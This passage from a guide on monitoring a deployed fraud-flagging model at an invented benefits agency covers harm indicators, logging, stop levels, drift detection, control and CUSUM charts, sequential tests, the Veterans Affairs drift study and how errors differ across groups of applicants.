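| Warning level | 70 | 15 | 8 |
| Stop level | 80 | One death or serious illness linked to a payment on hold | None |
| Authority to stop | Director of benefits | Director of benefits | Director of benefits |

Results for the first indicator arrive late. If an investigation takes six weeks, the agency learns in week seven how many of the flags from week one were wrongful. It should record each result under the week of the flag, because if it used the week the case closed, a batch of quick, easy cases could make the model look better or worse than it was.

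To keep its baseline current, the agency could give caseworkers 100 random applications a week, without the scores, and ask them to choose which to investigate. They would pick about ten, of which about eight would be legitimate. The agency would be investigating some honest people only for measurement, so it should keep paying them while it checks. Amsterdam did something similar before its pilot, when experts reinvestigated applications that the model had picked, with no consequences for the applicants.

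### Harms with no direct indicator

The agency can't count the people who never apply because they are afraid of being investigated, but it should keep this harm on the register and look for indirect signs. One sign is withdrawn applications, though a fraudster who learns of an investigation may also withdraw. Counting withdrawals also leaves out everyone who never applied, so the agency needs the survey. Because the evidence is indirect, this line has a warning level, at which the head of outreach must find out more, but no stop level.

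A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Another said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. The invented agency should design its survey and get it approved before launch, which would also let it collect a baseline.

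Staff behaviour can also signal problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, suggests that hospitals watch for clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the AI, reports of near misses, and changes in how long people take to process its output. At the invented agency, it would be worrying if caseworkers started to confirm flags within seconds.

### What to log from the first day

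An agency can add an indicator later, but it can't go back and record data that it never kept. For every application, including those that the model passes, the invented agency should log:

- the information that the model received, since later corrections may overwrite it;
- the score, the cutoff for a flag and the version of the model;
- who reviewed the flag, whether they overruled it and why;
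- the dates on which payment stopped and restarted;
- the result of the investigation and of any appeal.

The model version is easy to forget. Without it, the agency can't tell whether a rise in wrongful flags began with an update.

*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes rules that software can apply to AI agents as they run. One worked example is a system that sorts patients by urgency. It logs every case, including the model version, the system's confidence and the number of missing vital signs, and keeps the records for 365 days. A benefits agency would probably need to keep its records longer, because appeals and audits can come more than a year after a decision. But its log would hold sensitive details about some 52,000 applications a year, so the agency also needs strict limits on access and a deletion date.

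### Choosing warning and stop levels

A warning level is a value of a harm indicator, set in advance, at which the operator must investigate. At the stop level, the operator suspends use unless a named person justifies continuing.

The invented agency sets its stop level for wrongful flags at 80 per 100, the rate of its fallback, manual selection. At that level, both methods find 20 frauds a week and send 80 honest people for investigation, so the agency has no reason to prefer the model apart from any savings in staff time. The warning level is 70, halfway between the launch figure and the stop level. At 70, the model still sends ten fewer honest people for investigation each week than manual selection would, so the agency has time to find the cause of the increase before the advantage disappears.

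A rate per 100 flags can miss harm caused by a rise in the number of flags. Suppose the model starts to flag 150 applications a week and is still wrong about 60% of them. The indicator stays at 60, but 90 honest people a week now face investigation, ten more than under manual selection. Something similar happened in Amsterdam, where Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The invented agency could guard against this with a second stop level of 80 wrongful flags per 1,000 applications. The director might still decide that catching more fraud justifies the extra investigations, but would have to defend that decision openly.

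Warning and stop levels differ from control limits, which are statistical bounds calculated from a system's normal variation. A figure beyond a control limit suggests that something has changed, whether or not the change matters. An agency with millions of applications could be almost certain that its rate had risen from 60 to 61, but that rise would be far too small to justify stopping. A very small agency could pass 70 in a single week by chance.

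The control limits and the stop level also need different maintenance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators recalibrate alert thresholds and statistical baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to the system. This makes sense for control limits, but if the invented agency reset its stop level every quarter to fit recent results, a model that slowly got worse might never reach it. The agency should change the stop level only when it learns something new about the harm or the fallback.

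Other operators can't simply copy these numbers. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to define warning and stop thresholds in advance. They propose no universal cutoff and want each laboratory to set its own criteria, including a meaningful improvement over its existing workflow. They acknowledge that nobody has formally validated their framework.

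Using the fallback as the standard makes the stop level lenient when the fallback is bad. Manual selection at the invented agency is wrong 80 times in 100, so a model that is wrong 79 times in 100 would be allowed to continue. The comparison shows whether switching off the model would help honest applicants, but not whether the agency should investigate people on such weak grounds. The agency may decide to set a stricter level for both the model and manual selection.

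### Other grounds for a stop level

Some stop levels don't depend on the fallback. If the model's flags unlawfully discriminate against an ethnic group, the agency can't defend them by pointing out that its caseworkers discriminate too.

Amsterdam ended its pilot for a reason of this kind. The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. That reason would apply whether or not the model worked, which two accounts of the pilot disagree about. The account on openresearch.amsterdam, a site that hosts the city's research, is more favourable to the model than the one by Lighthouse Reports. It describes a final evaluation in which Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

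The decision also returned the city to a manual process that, according to its own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. A former data scientist on the project told the journalists that going back was itself a decision, with its own bias. An operator that adopts a legal stop level should therefore check whether its fallback complies with the same law.

Other stop levels concern harm that no benefit can offset, and a single case may be enough to reach them. In the example in *Policy Cards*, the patient-sorting system must never issue a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or rank a patient without vital signs. Any of these triggers the rollback plan, however well the system scores on its other targets.

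The invented agency treats a death or serious illness the same way if it is linked to a payment on hold. Switching to manual selection would not remove this danger, because the caseworkers' flags also stop payments. The agency has to suspend the practice of withholding money during an investigation, and the register should record this so that nobody switches off the model and assumes applicants are safe.

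### Frequency, cost and independence

How often to check depends on how quickly harm builds up. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, quotes a clinical informatics chief who recalled that the hospital monitored nothing about five years earlier, but then decided to check each model at least once a year. At the invented agency, if wrongful flags rose from 60 to 80 a week just after an annual check, about 1,040 additional honest people would face investigation before the next one. With monthly checks, about 90 would.

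Investigations take six weeks, which would add another 120 people in either case, because the agency can't see the rise until the cases close. Once it checks monthly, it may gain more by finishing investigations sooner than by checking more often. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends scheduled reviews, for example weekly or monthly, and extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or an update.

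Most of the cost is staff time. If the invented agency rechecks ten closed investigations a week at three hours each, the work fills most of one person's week. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" and implied that some organisations avoid it for that reason. One said that a provider has little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Another said that makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, adds that most health systems don't yet have the staff or funding to monitor comprehensively.

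An agency with a small budget could measure fewer harms well, starting with the most severe. It should still keep the others on the register, marked as unmeasured, so that nobody later mistakes missing data for an absence of harm.

Part of the money should go to someone outside the team that relies on the system. In Michigan, for example, an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud led to charges of misrepresentation against more than 40,000 people in its first two years. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found that 93% did not involve fraud, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An indicator based on the unemployment agency's own decisions would have counted all of those cases as correct flags. The invented agency's register therefore includes a second check of closed files.

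Participants in NIST's workshops had similar doubts about self-inspection. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the conflicts of interest of an internal audit and the limited access to data of an external one. For the invented agency, a reasonable compromise would be for its quality manager to produce the weekly figures and for an outside auditor to recheck a random sample of files each year. The agency would grant the auditor a right of access before launch.

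### What the provider and the deployer can each see

As the deployer, only the hypothetical agency knows which flags were wrongful and how long each family waited for its money. The provider knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version, and it may have other customers whose results it can compare.

That wider view matters most for rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one application in 50,000. The agency would see it about once a year and would probably mistake it for a clerical error. A provider with 20 customers of the same size could see about 20 cases a year and recognise a pattern, as long as the customers reported them.

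Developers and the organisations that adopt their systems often don't have the same information. Participants in NIST's workshops spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and Rao and colleagues cite research on legal obstacles to sharing data, since activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't share without consent. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) has developers track drift and system stability while adopting organisations track safety in use. It warns that data silos may limit the exchange of information between them.

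The contract is the best place to settle this. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and deployers explicitly divide their monitoring duties when they agree on a purchase. The invented agency could require the provider to give notice before every update, summarize faults that other customers have found, and share the scores and version numbers for the agency's own log. In return, the agency could send the provider counts of wrongful flags, with personal details removed.

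### How plans fail

Many plans measure whatever is easy to measure. NIST's participants cited the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is readily available. The hypothetical agency's computers already record how fast the model responds and how many applications it scores, so a hurried team might fill the register with those figures and leave out the families waiting for money.

Convenient data can mislead even when it seems relevant. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, describes a widely used tool that estimated patients' future needs from the cost of their healthcare. The tool underestimated the risk for Black patients because barriers in the health system had affected the data. An agency that estimated wrongful flags from the number of appeals could make a similar mistake, since the people with the least time, money or confidence may be the least likely to appeal.

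Starting with the available data can still be reasonable. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how the university began monitoring its AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. It reviewed the literature, then reached consensus on an initial set of feasible measures. The danger is that an initial set becomes permanent and nobody returns to the harms that were hard to measure.

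Staff can also learn to satisfy a measure without reducing the harm. NIST's participants described this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Investigators at the invented agency could lower the count of wrongful flags by recording a trivial paperwork error as fraud, or by leaving cases open when they find nothing. The definition of a bad application is loose enough to allow this. Amsterdam admitted that how it labelled applications as worth investigating was open to subjective interpretation.

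The agency can spot such tactics by tracking a second figure that they would make worse, such as the number of cases still open after 60 days. The second check of closed files also helps if investigators can't predict which files it will cover.

Under other plans, an alarm is raised but nobody acts on it. One of NIST's participants found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers monitoring of access to health records, recommends designated reviewers with protected time, coverage at least five days a week, and a backlog of no more than two weeks. Without protected time, reviewers have to fit alarms around their other work.

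The invented agency's plan should therefore give each level a deadline and a deputy. When wrongful flags reach 70, for example, the quality manager might have five working days to report a likely cause to the director. At 80, the director, or the deputy if the director is away, suspends the model or signs a written justification for continuing. The agency can wait until it knows the cause to decide whether to correct, restrict or withdraw the model.

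The stop level also depends on the agency's ability to work without the model. If the agency has moved its caseworkers to other jobs since launch, nobody can select 100 applications a week by hand, and the director will be under pressure to keep a failing model running. The agency can check whether the manual process still works by switching the model off for a day each quarter.

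## Measuring whether the system still performs as intended

Once its monitoring plan is running, the hypothetical benefits agency gets a count of wrongful flags every week. The count might be 57 one week and 64 the next even if nothing has changed, so the agency needs a way to distinguish chance variation from a real decline in performance. It also has to decide which data to check, because some changes are visible in application forms on the day the forms arrive, while others appear only when investigators close their cases about six weeks later.

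### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect a system's inputs x, the outcomes y that it predicts, or the relation between them, which are changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) respectively. For the agency, this means a change in the mix of applications, the share that are fraudulent, or the chance that an application with given details is fraudulent.

| Kind of drift | Example at the invented agency | Earliest evidence |
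|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A hotel chain closes for the winter and more seasonal workers apply | The forms, on the same day |
| Outcomes | A new identity check deters fraudsters, and fraud falls from 5% of applications to 3% | Closed investigations, after about six weeks |
| Relation between them | A new rule lets applicants keep small side earnings, so irregular income no longer suggests fraud | Closed investigations, after about six weeks |

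These kinds of change often occur together. For example, if seasonal workers commit less fraud than other applicants, an influx of them changes the mix of applications and lowers the overall fraud rate.

The new rule on earnings could harm applicants the most, because the model would keep flagging people for something that is now allowed, while the forms would look the same as before. The agency would learn of the problem from closed investigations, unless someone who knew about the rule told the monitoring team.

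### Checking that the system runs

The easiest check is whether the system is running at all, and on the right cases. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that its staff developed. Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, staff often learned of a fault when a radiologist reported missing results.

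Every day, automatic emails alert technical staff to failures and high memory use, and users file tickets when they find errors. Every week, staff compare each algorithm's number of runs with control limits. This check revealed that two algorithms had stopped running altogether:

- One maps nerve pathways in brain scans. Someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they had updated the routing rules.
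- The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Changes to the clinic's technical systems had cut it off from its images. The clinic already had another model that could do the job, so it decommissioned this one.

The weekly check also revealed a surge in how often people accepted or rejected one algorithm's results. A new user looking for kidney stone results had been responding to body composition results by mistake. The mistake mattered because a response can send information to the patient's record. The clinic improved its training materials.

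Some faults became clear only at the annual review. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, but each failure looked like a separate problem. When staff pooled the cases, they found that the algorithm often failed on the large images and thin slices that new scanners often produced. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the algorithm's outline and 19 minutes with it. The clinic stopped sending these images to the algorithm and developed a new model.

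Most of these faults concerned whether the software ran on the right images. Cook and colleagues report much less about whether the results were correct, and a team's account of the faults it caught can't show how many it missed. But the weekly count takes almost no effort, and the invented agency could copy it by counting the applications that receive a score. If scoring stopped, applicants would be unlikely to report it, since they would have no reason to complain about not being investigated.

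### What input checks can show

The agency can also compare this month's applications with those from a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The agency sorts an input into bins, such as income bands, and compares the current share of applications in each bin, a, with the reference share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e).

The index is zero when the shares are identical, and a common industry threshold for raising an alarm is 0.2. Suppose seasonal workers go from 10% of applicants to 15%. With two bins, seasonal and other, the index is only 0.02. The share would have to reach about 27% to set off the alarm. If the model wrongly flags seasonal workers more often than other people, many of them could face investigation before the index reaches 0.2.

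The population stability index (PSI) can raise false alarms when batches of data are small. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five drift detectors on a public dataset about people's incomes. It simulated 30 days of monitoring and drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 records, about 12 with 150 and fewer than two with 200.

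Small samples can set off false alarms because they rarely match the reference shares exactly. With ten bins and n records, chance alone produces a PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and close to the alarm threshold. The invented agency could avoid most of these alarms by running the check weekly, on 1,000 applications, instead of daily, on about 200.

The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, also missed almost all the real changes that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one input at a time, did best overall. Making the thresholds stricter to account for the number of inputs didn't change the counts in Singh's detailed results, although he concludes that it reduces false alarms. The study used one dataset, so the batch sizes are a rough guide at most.

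A drift detector may correctly detect a change in inputs that has no bearing on harm. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a city that draws a boundary between two police districts to balance their workload. If calls rise evenly across the city, the detector may raise an alarm even though the boundary is still the best one. The boundary may need to change if the same number of calls moves from one neighbourhood to another.

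RADAR estimates how much better the best available decision would be than the one in use under current conditions, and raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a tolerance. In the paper's experiments, which included a police-zone planning task, it separated harmful from harmless changes more reliably than general drift detectors. It requires the operator to know the general form of what the decision was meant to optimise. The invented agency could ask more simply whether a different cutoff would now flag far fewer honest applicants without missing much more fraud.

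An operator can also monitor the system's outputs, which arrive as quickly as its inputs. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a platform that monitors both inputs and outputs at two institutions in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Some of the team work for the company that makes the platform. The team ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products and looked for unusual images, changes in how often the AI reported each finding, and changes in how often human readers accepted its output.

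At the first site, the platform marked 78 of 898 images as unusual, and 90% of those had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The count of 78 is weak evidence about drift, though, because the team set the threshold so that slightly fewer than one image in ten would exceed it in any case.

The AI's outputs were mostly stable, but the platform raised four signals. One was that a product had begun to report a mass in the middle of the chest more often than expected. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the AI had become worse or more patients had masses. Some signals may also have been due to chance, since the team ran many checks without adjusting for their number. At the second site, readers accepted the AI's output more often as the study went on, which could mean that they had learned when to trust it or that they had stopped checking carefully.

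The team could not analyse inputs or outputs at the second site because the platform had deleted the raw data after 30 days. An agency with the same limit whose outcomes take six weeks to arrive would lose the original records before it knew which flags were wrongful.

Input and output checks are worth running because they can give the invented agency a six-week head start. When a check raises an alarm, the agency could investigate the affected applications sooner to find out whether more flags are wrongful. It shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm from an input check as evidence that applicants are safe.

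### Outcomes that nobody collects

Outcome checks measure the harm directly, but only for the applications that the hypothetical agency investigates. A model that misses more and more fraud could therefore look stable if its flags are still correct as often as before.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that would report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules currently prohibit. If radiologists stopped reading those X-rays, hospitals could no longer find the AI's mistakes by comparing its reports with radiologists' reports. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

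The invented agency can do the same with applications. Suppose it investigates 20 of the 900 unflagged applications each week, chosen at random. Over a year it checks 1,040 of 46,800, or one in 45, and finds 12 frauds. Each one stands for 45, so the model missed about 540 frauds that year. It caught 2,080, so

estimated sensitivity = 2,080 / (2,080 + 540) = 79%.

The sensitivity estimate is based on 12 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 69% to 88%. A year of sampling could therefore reveal a severe drop in the model's performance but not a modest one.

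The agency could get more from the same number of investigations by sampling more heavily among applications that scored just below the cutoff, where it expects most of the missed fraud. It must weight each fraud it finds by the inverse of that application's chance of selection. If it checks 15 of the 100 unflagged applications with the highest scores, each fraud found there counts as 100/15, or about 6.7. If it checks 5 of the other 800, each fraud found there counts as 160. A single fraud in the second group would change the estimate a lot, so the agency shouldn't check too few applications in that group.

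Random checks also burden honest people, more than 1,000 of whom would have to answer an investigator's questions each year for the sake of measurement. The agency should keep paying them during the checks. It should also avoid telling investigators which applications came from the random sample, since they might look less hard for fraud in files the model had passed.

### A control chart for wrongful flags

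For the flags themselves, the invented agency has an outcome every time, and it can plot the weekly share of wrongful flags on a control chart. The chart has a centre line at the normal rate, p, and control limits on either side. For n flags a week, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the weekly share varies by chance. *PCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the widely used statistics package SAS, lists three standard errors, or "three sigma", as the default. With 100 flags a week and a normal rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The limits are 45.3% and 74.7%, so the agency investigates any week with 75 or more wrongful flags, or 45 or fewer. A very low count also matters because investigators may have started to record trivial errors as fraud.

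If nothing has changed, about 0.27% of weeks will fall outside the limits, or roughly one false alarm every 370 weeks. The warning level of 70 would be a poor substitute for the upper limit because chance alone would produce a count of 70 or more about once a year.

The chart is slow to detect a moderate deterioration. Suppose the true rate rises to 70%. The standard error is now 4.6 points, and the upper limit is 4.7 points above the new rate, or 1.02 standard errors. The weekly share exceeds the limit with a probability of about 15.3%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.153, or about 6.5 weeks. (This uses the normal approximation. An exact calculation with whole numbers of flags gives 6.1.)

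An agency with 20 flags a week would have limits of about 27% and 93%. The upper limit would be above the invented agency's stop level of 80%, so the chart would be almost useless for protecting applicants. The smaller agency could combine five weeks of flags into each point, but it would then wait longer for each one.

Adding rules about patterns, such as an alarm after eight weeks in a row above the centre line, can speed up detection. NCSS's *P Charts*, a guide from another statistics software company, warns that such rules help to find smaller changes but also raise more false alarms. With several rules, the average time between false alarms becomes very short.

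### Adding up small excesses

A control chart treats each week separately, so four weeks in a row at 70 count for no more than one. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the excesses together. The agency first converts each week's share of wrongful flags, s, into standard errors from the normal rate:

z = (s − 0.60) / 0.049.

It then updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k),

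and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. The reference value, k, is the amount of excess that the chart ignores each week, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. A second total, calculated in the same way with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

With k = 1 and h = 2.5, the agency can keep the running total in whole flags. Each week it adds the number of wrongful flags above 65, or subtracts the shortfall, without letting the total go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 12. If four weeks have 68, 71, 66 and 72 wrongful flags, the weekly totals are 3, 9, 10 and 17, so the alarm comes in the fourth week. The control chart would have raised no alarm, because no week reached 75.

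SAS publishes tables of the average time a CUSUM chart takes to raise an alarm. The table below combines these figures with the calculation for the control chart. The CUSUM figures are for rises of exactly one and two standard errors, which are very close to 65% and 70%.

| Chart | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise to 65% | Weeks to detect a rise to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three sigma | 370 | 48 | 6.5 |
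| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 358 | 13 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10 | 4.0 |

The first CUSUM chart detects the rise to 70% in half the time the control chart takes, with about the same rate of false alarms. The usual advice is to set k at half the size of the change that matters most, which is why k = 1 does better for a rise of two standard errors and k = 0.5 for a rise of one. A control chart is useful alongside a CUSUM because it is easy to read and signals a very bad week immediately.

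Cases take six weeks to close whichever chart the agency uses. Including that delay, the agency would learn of a rise to 70% after about 9 weeks with the first CUSUM chart and 12.5 weeks with the control chart. At ten additional wrongful flags a week, roughly 90 more honest people would be flagged by then with the CUSUM chart, compared with 125 with the control chart.

The CUSUM chart also depends heavily on an accurate normal rate. If the agency estimates that rate from only eight weeks of flags, the estimate could easily be 1.7 percentage points too low. Every ordinary week would then count as slightly worse than normal, and based on SAS's figures, the chart would give a false alarm every 70 to 190 weeks instead of every 358.

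### The cost of stricter thresholds

False alarms increase in proportion to the number of indicators. If the invented agency checked 20 independent indicators every week at three sigma, it should expect 20 × 52 × 0.0027, or about 2.8 false alarms a year. That is manageable if someone has time to investigate them. With 200 indicators, it should expect about one every two weeks, and staff might start to ignore them.

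Raising the alarm thresholds reduces false alarms but lets a faulty system run longer. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured this trade-off with simulated patients. Their CUSUM chart tracked the gap in a medical model's error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with public Medicaid cover or no insurance. They ran the simulation 48 times, for 16 diseases and three groups of patients. Partway through each run, they made the model miss more sick patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured.

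| Threshold, in multiples of normal variation | Changes detected, of 48 | False alarms | Average number of patients scored before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 59 | About 1,800 |
| 6 | 40 | 27 | About 3,000 |
| 8 | 38 | 11 | About 3,400 |

The last column understates the cost of a strict threshold, because it leaves out the runs in which the chart never detected the change.

The averages also hide differences between the three groups of patients. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one group, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The groups were random draws from the same simulation, so fairly small differences in their normal variation were enough to make one chart oversensitive and another too slow. All the data was synthetic, so the exact delays would not carry over to a real hospital.

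The invented agency should therefore be wary of a threshold its provider tuned on another customer's data. It would do better to collect its own data during a stable period, decide how many false alarms it can investigate each year, and set the threshold to match. It could also use its most sensitive charts only for the most serious harms and check other harms less often.

### Tests that allow constant checking

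An ordinary statistical test doesn't account for repeated checks, which staff will want to run after a worrying week. Its 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test, so an agency that tested each week's figures separately would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²).

Sequential tests solve this problem, and one family of them works like a series of bets. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the idea to AI systems. Imagine that the invented agency has promised that no more than 60% of its flags are wrongful, and that a sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the promise on every flag. After each result, the sceptic's wealth becomes

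new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (z − ε)).

Here z is 1 if the flag was wrongful and 0 if it was correct, ε is the promised maximum of 0.60, and λ is the size of the bet. The sceptic must choose a λ between 0 and 1/ε before seeing the result.

If the promise is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however often anyone checks. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the agency raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

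With λ = 0.4, each wrongful flag multiplies the wealth by 1.16 and each correct flag multiplies it by 0.76. If the true rate of wrongful flags is 60%, the average multiplier is 1. If the rate is 70%, the wealth tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 140 flags, or roughly a week and a half of results.

In this simple version, the sceptic loses money while the system is working well, which delays a later alarm. After ten weeks at 60%, the sceptic's wealth would typically be close to zero, and a rise to 70% would then take about 11 weeks to produce an alarm. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the size of the bet as results come in, and betting nothing when the results so far give no reason to bet. They can also base the bets on recent results only, although this is riskier if those results happen to be misleading.

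Tests of the method used photographs, satellite images and measurements from a ship's turbine. Raising an alarm whenever the running average exceeded the limit caused too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate but generally took longer to detect real problems.

The guarantee covers the whole life of the test, which an ordinary CUSUM chart cannot offer. A chart that averages one false alarm every 358 weeks has about an even chance of raising one within five years. The betting test therefore suits commitments where wrongly declaring a breach would have serious consequences, such as a limit in a contract with the provider. The CUSUM chart is better for everyday use, where the agency wants to detect changes quickly and can tolerate an occasional unnecessary investigation.

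The agency must enter its results into the betting test in an order that doesn't depend on the results themselves, such as the order in which the model raised the flags. If it entered cases as they closed, and wrongful flags took less time to resolve than frauds, the test could raise an alarm even though the promise was true.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm means something has probably changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), a large study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, shows how much the cause can matter. It examined a model that estimates how likely a veteran is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The department uses the scores to identify high-risk patients and report on the quality of their care.

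The study covered about 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. For each year from 2016 to 2020, Kolla and colleagues took each veteran's December score and checked what had happened to them by the following March. The department deployed this version of the model only in January 2019, so the team recalculated the scores with the original formula. They counted a veteran as flagged if the score was in the top 10%.

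Positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the first and last years. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change in the false positive rate added 18,288 false positives. The scores did not drift significantly between 2016 and 2018, so most of the change coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic.

The study's table of results suggests that the model has not become worse at its job, although at first it appears to have. The sensitivity and false positive rate below are calculated from that table.

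| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who went into hospital or died (prevalence) | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Flagged, and did so | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Flagged, and did not | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Sensitivity | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.49% | 8.83% |

The model found almost the same share of the veterans who went on to hospital or died. What changed most was the number of such veterans. To see how much this matters, take the formula for positive predictive value, keep the sensitivity and false positive rate from 2016, and change only the prevalence:

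(0.484 × 0.0297) / (0.484 × 0.0297 + 0.0849 × 0.9703) = 14.9%.

Falling prevalence alone therefore accounts for about 3.4 of the 4 percentage points. It probably also explains most of the rest. The model flags the top tenth of veterans every year, so when fewer veterans are hospitalized or die, more of the flags have to be false. With one veteran in ten flagged and sensitivity unchanged, positive predictive value would have been 14.4%, almost exactly the value the study reported.

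Kolla and colleagues also attribute some of the drift to changes in the model's inputs, such as the number of clinic visits and the use of telehealth. Their own test gives this explanation little support, because retraining the model without the changed inputs did not reduce the drift.

Kolla and colleagues mention quarantine measures as one possible reason for fewer hospital stays, so the fall in prevalence may not mean that veterans were healthier. A seriously ill veteran whom the model flagged but who stayed at home during the pandemic would count as a false positive, even though the model was right about their health. The department would have to look at individual cases to find out how often this happened.

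A manager might have missed the problem by relying on two measures that barely changed between 2018 and 2020. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. The department also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which was 2.9% for 2018 and 2.8% for 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received that care, the proportion of false positives rose from 61% to 69%, so the makeup of the group changed while its share stayed nearly the same.

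The department could make these comparisons because it knew the outcome for every veteran, flagged or not. The hypothetical agency would need its random sample of unflagged applications to tell whether fraud had fallen or the model had become worse at detecting it.

Suppose the agency's model always flags the 100 highest scores each week, and fraudulent applications fall from 50 a week to 25. If the model still catches four in five of them, 20 flags are correct and 80 are wrongful, which is the agency's stop level. Retraining would help little, because the model still ranks applications as well as before. The agency could instead flag fewer applications, which would spare some honest people but would miss more fraud.

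It would also need to measure again how often its fallback, manual selection, is wrong. The stop level of 80 was based on manual selection when fraud was twice as common. Caseworkers who choose 100 applications by hand would now probably be wrong about 90 of them, so switching off the model at that level would send more honest people for investigation than leaving it on.

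## Measuring which groups bear the errors

The invented benefits agency's weekly count of wrongful flags covers everyone the model flags, so it can stay level while one group fares much worse. Suppose 8 of the 100 flags each week fall on disabled applicants. At launch, 5 of those 8 flags are wrongful, along with 55 of the other 92. A year later, the figures are 7 of 8 and 53 of 92. The total is still 60, so a control chart of the total raises no alarm.

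The agency can find such a change only by counting errors separately for each group. It also has to choose which measure to compare, because a group can do worse than others on one and better on another.

### Comparisons that disagree

The invented figures below split one week's 1,000 applications between single parents and everyone else. They add up to the agency's usual totals of 100 flags, 60 of them wrongful, and 10 missed frauds.

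| Measure | Single parents (200 applications, 20 fraudulent) | Others (800 applications, 30 fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: flags / applications | 40 / 200 = 20% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |
| Wrongful share of flags: wrongful flags / flags | 22 / 40 = 55% | 38 / 60 = 63% |
| False positive rate: wrongful flags / legitimate applications | 22 / 180 = 12% | 38 / 770 = 5% |
| Missed cases: unflagged frauds / frauds | 2 / 20 = 10% | 8 / 30 = 27% |
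| Severity: payments on hold for over 30 days / wrongful flags | 4 / 22 = 18% | 2 / 38 = 5% |

An official could rightly defend the model by pointing out that its flags are more often correct for single parents than for other applicants. A campaigner could reply, also rightly, that an honest single parent is about two and a half times as likely as another honest applicant to be investigated, and therefore more likely to go without money for a month.

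The measures disagree because fraud is more common among the single parents in this example. For any group,

false positive rate = sensitivity × (p / (1 − p)) × (w / (1 − w)),

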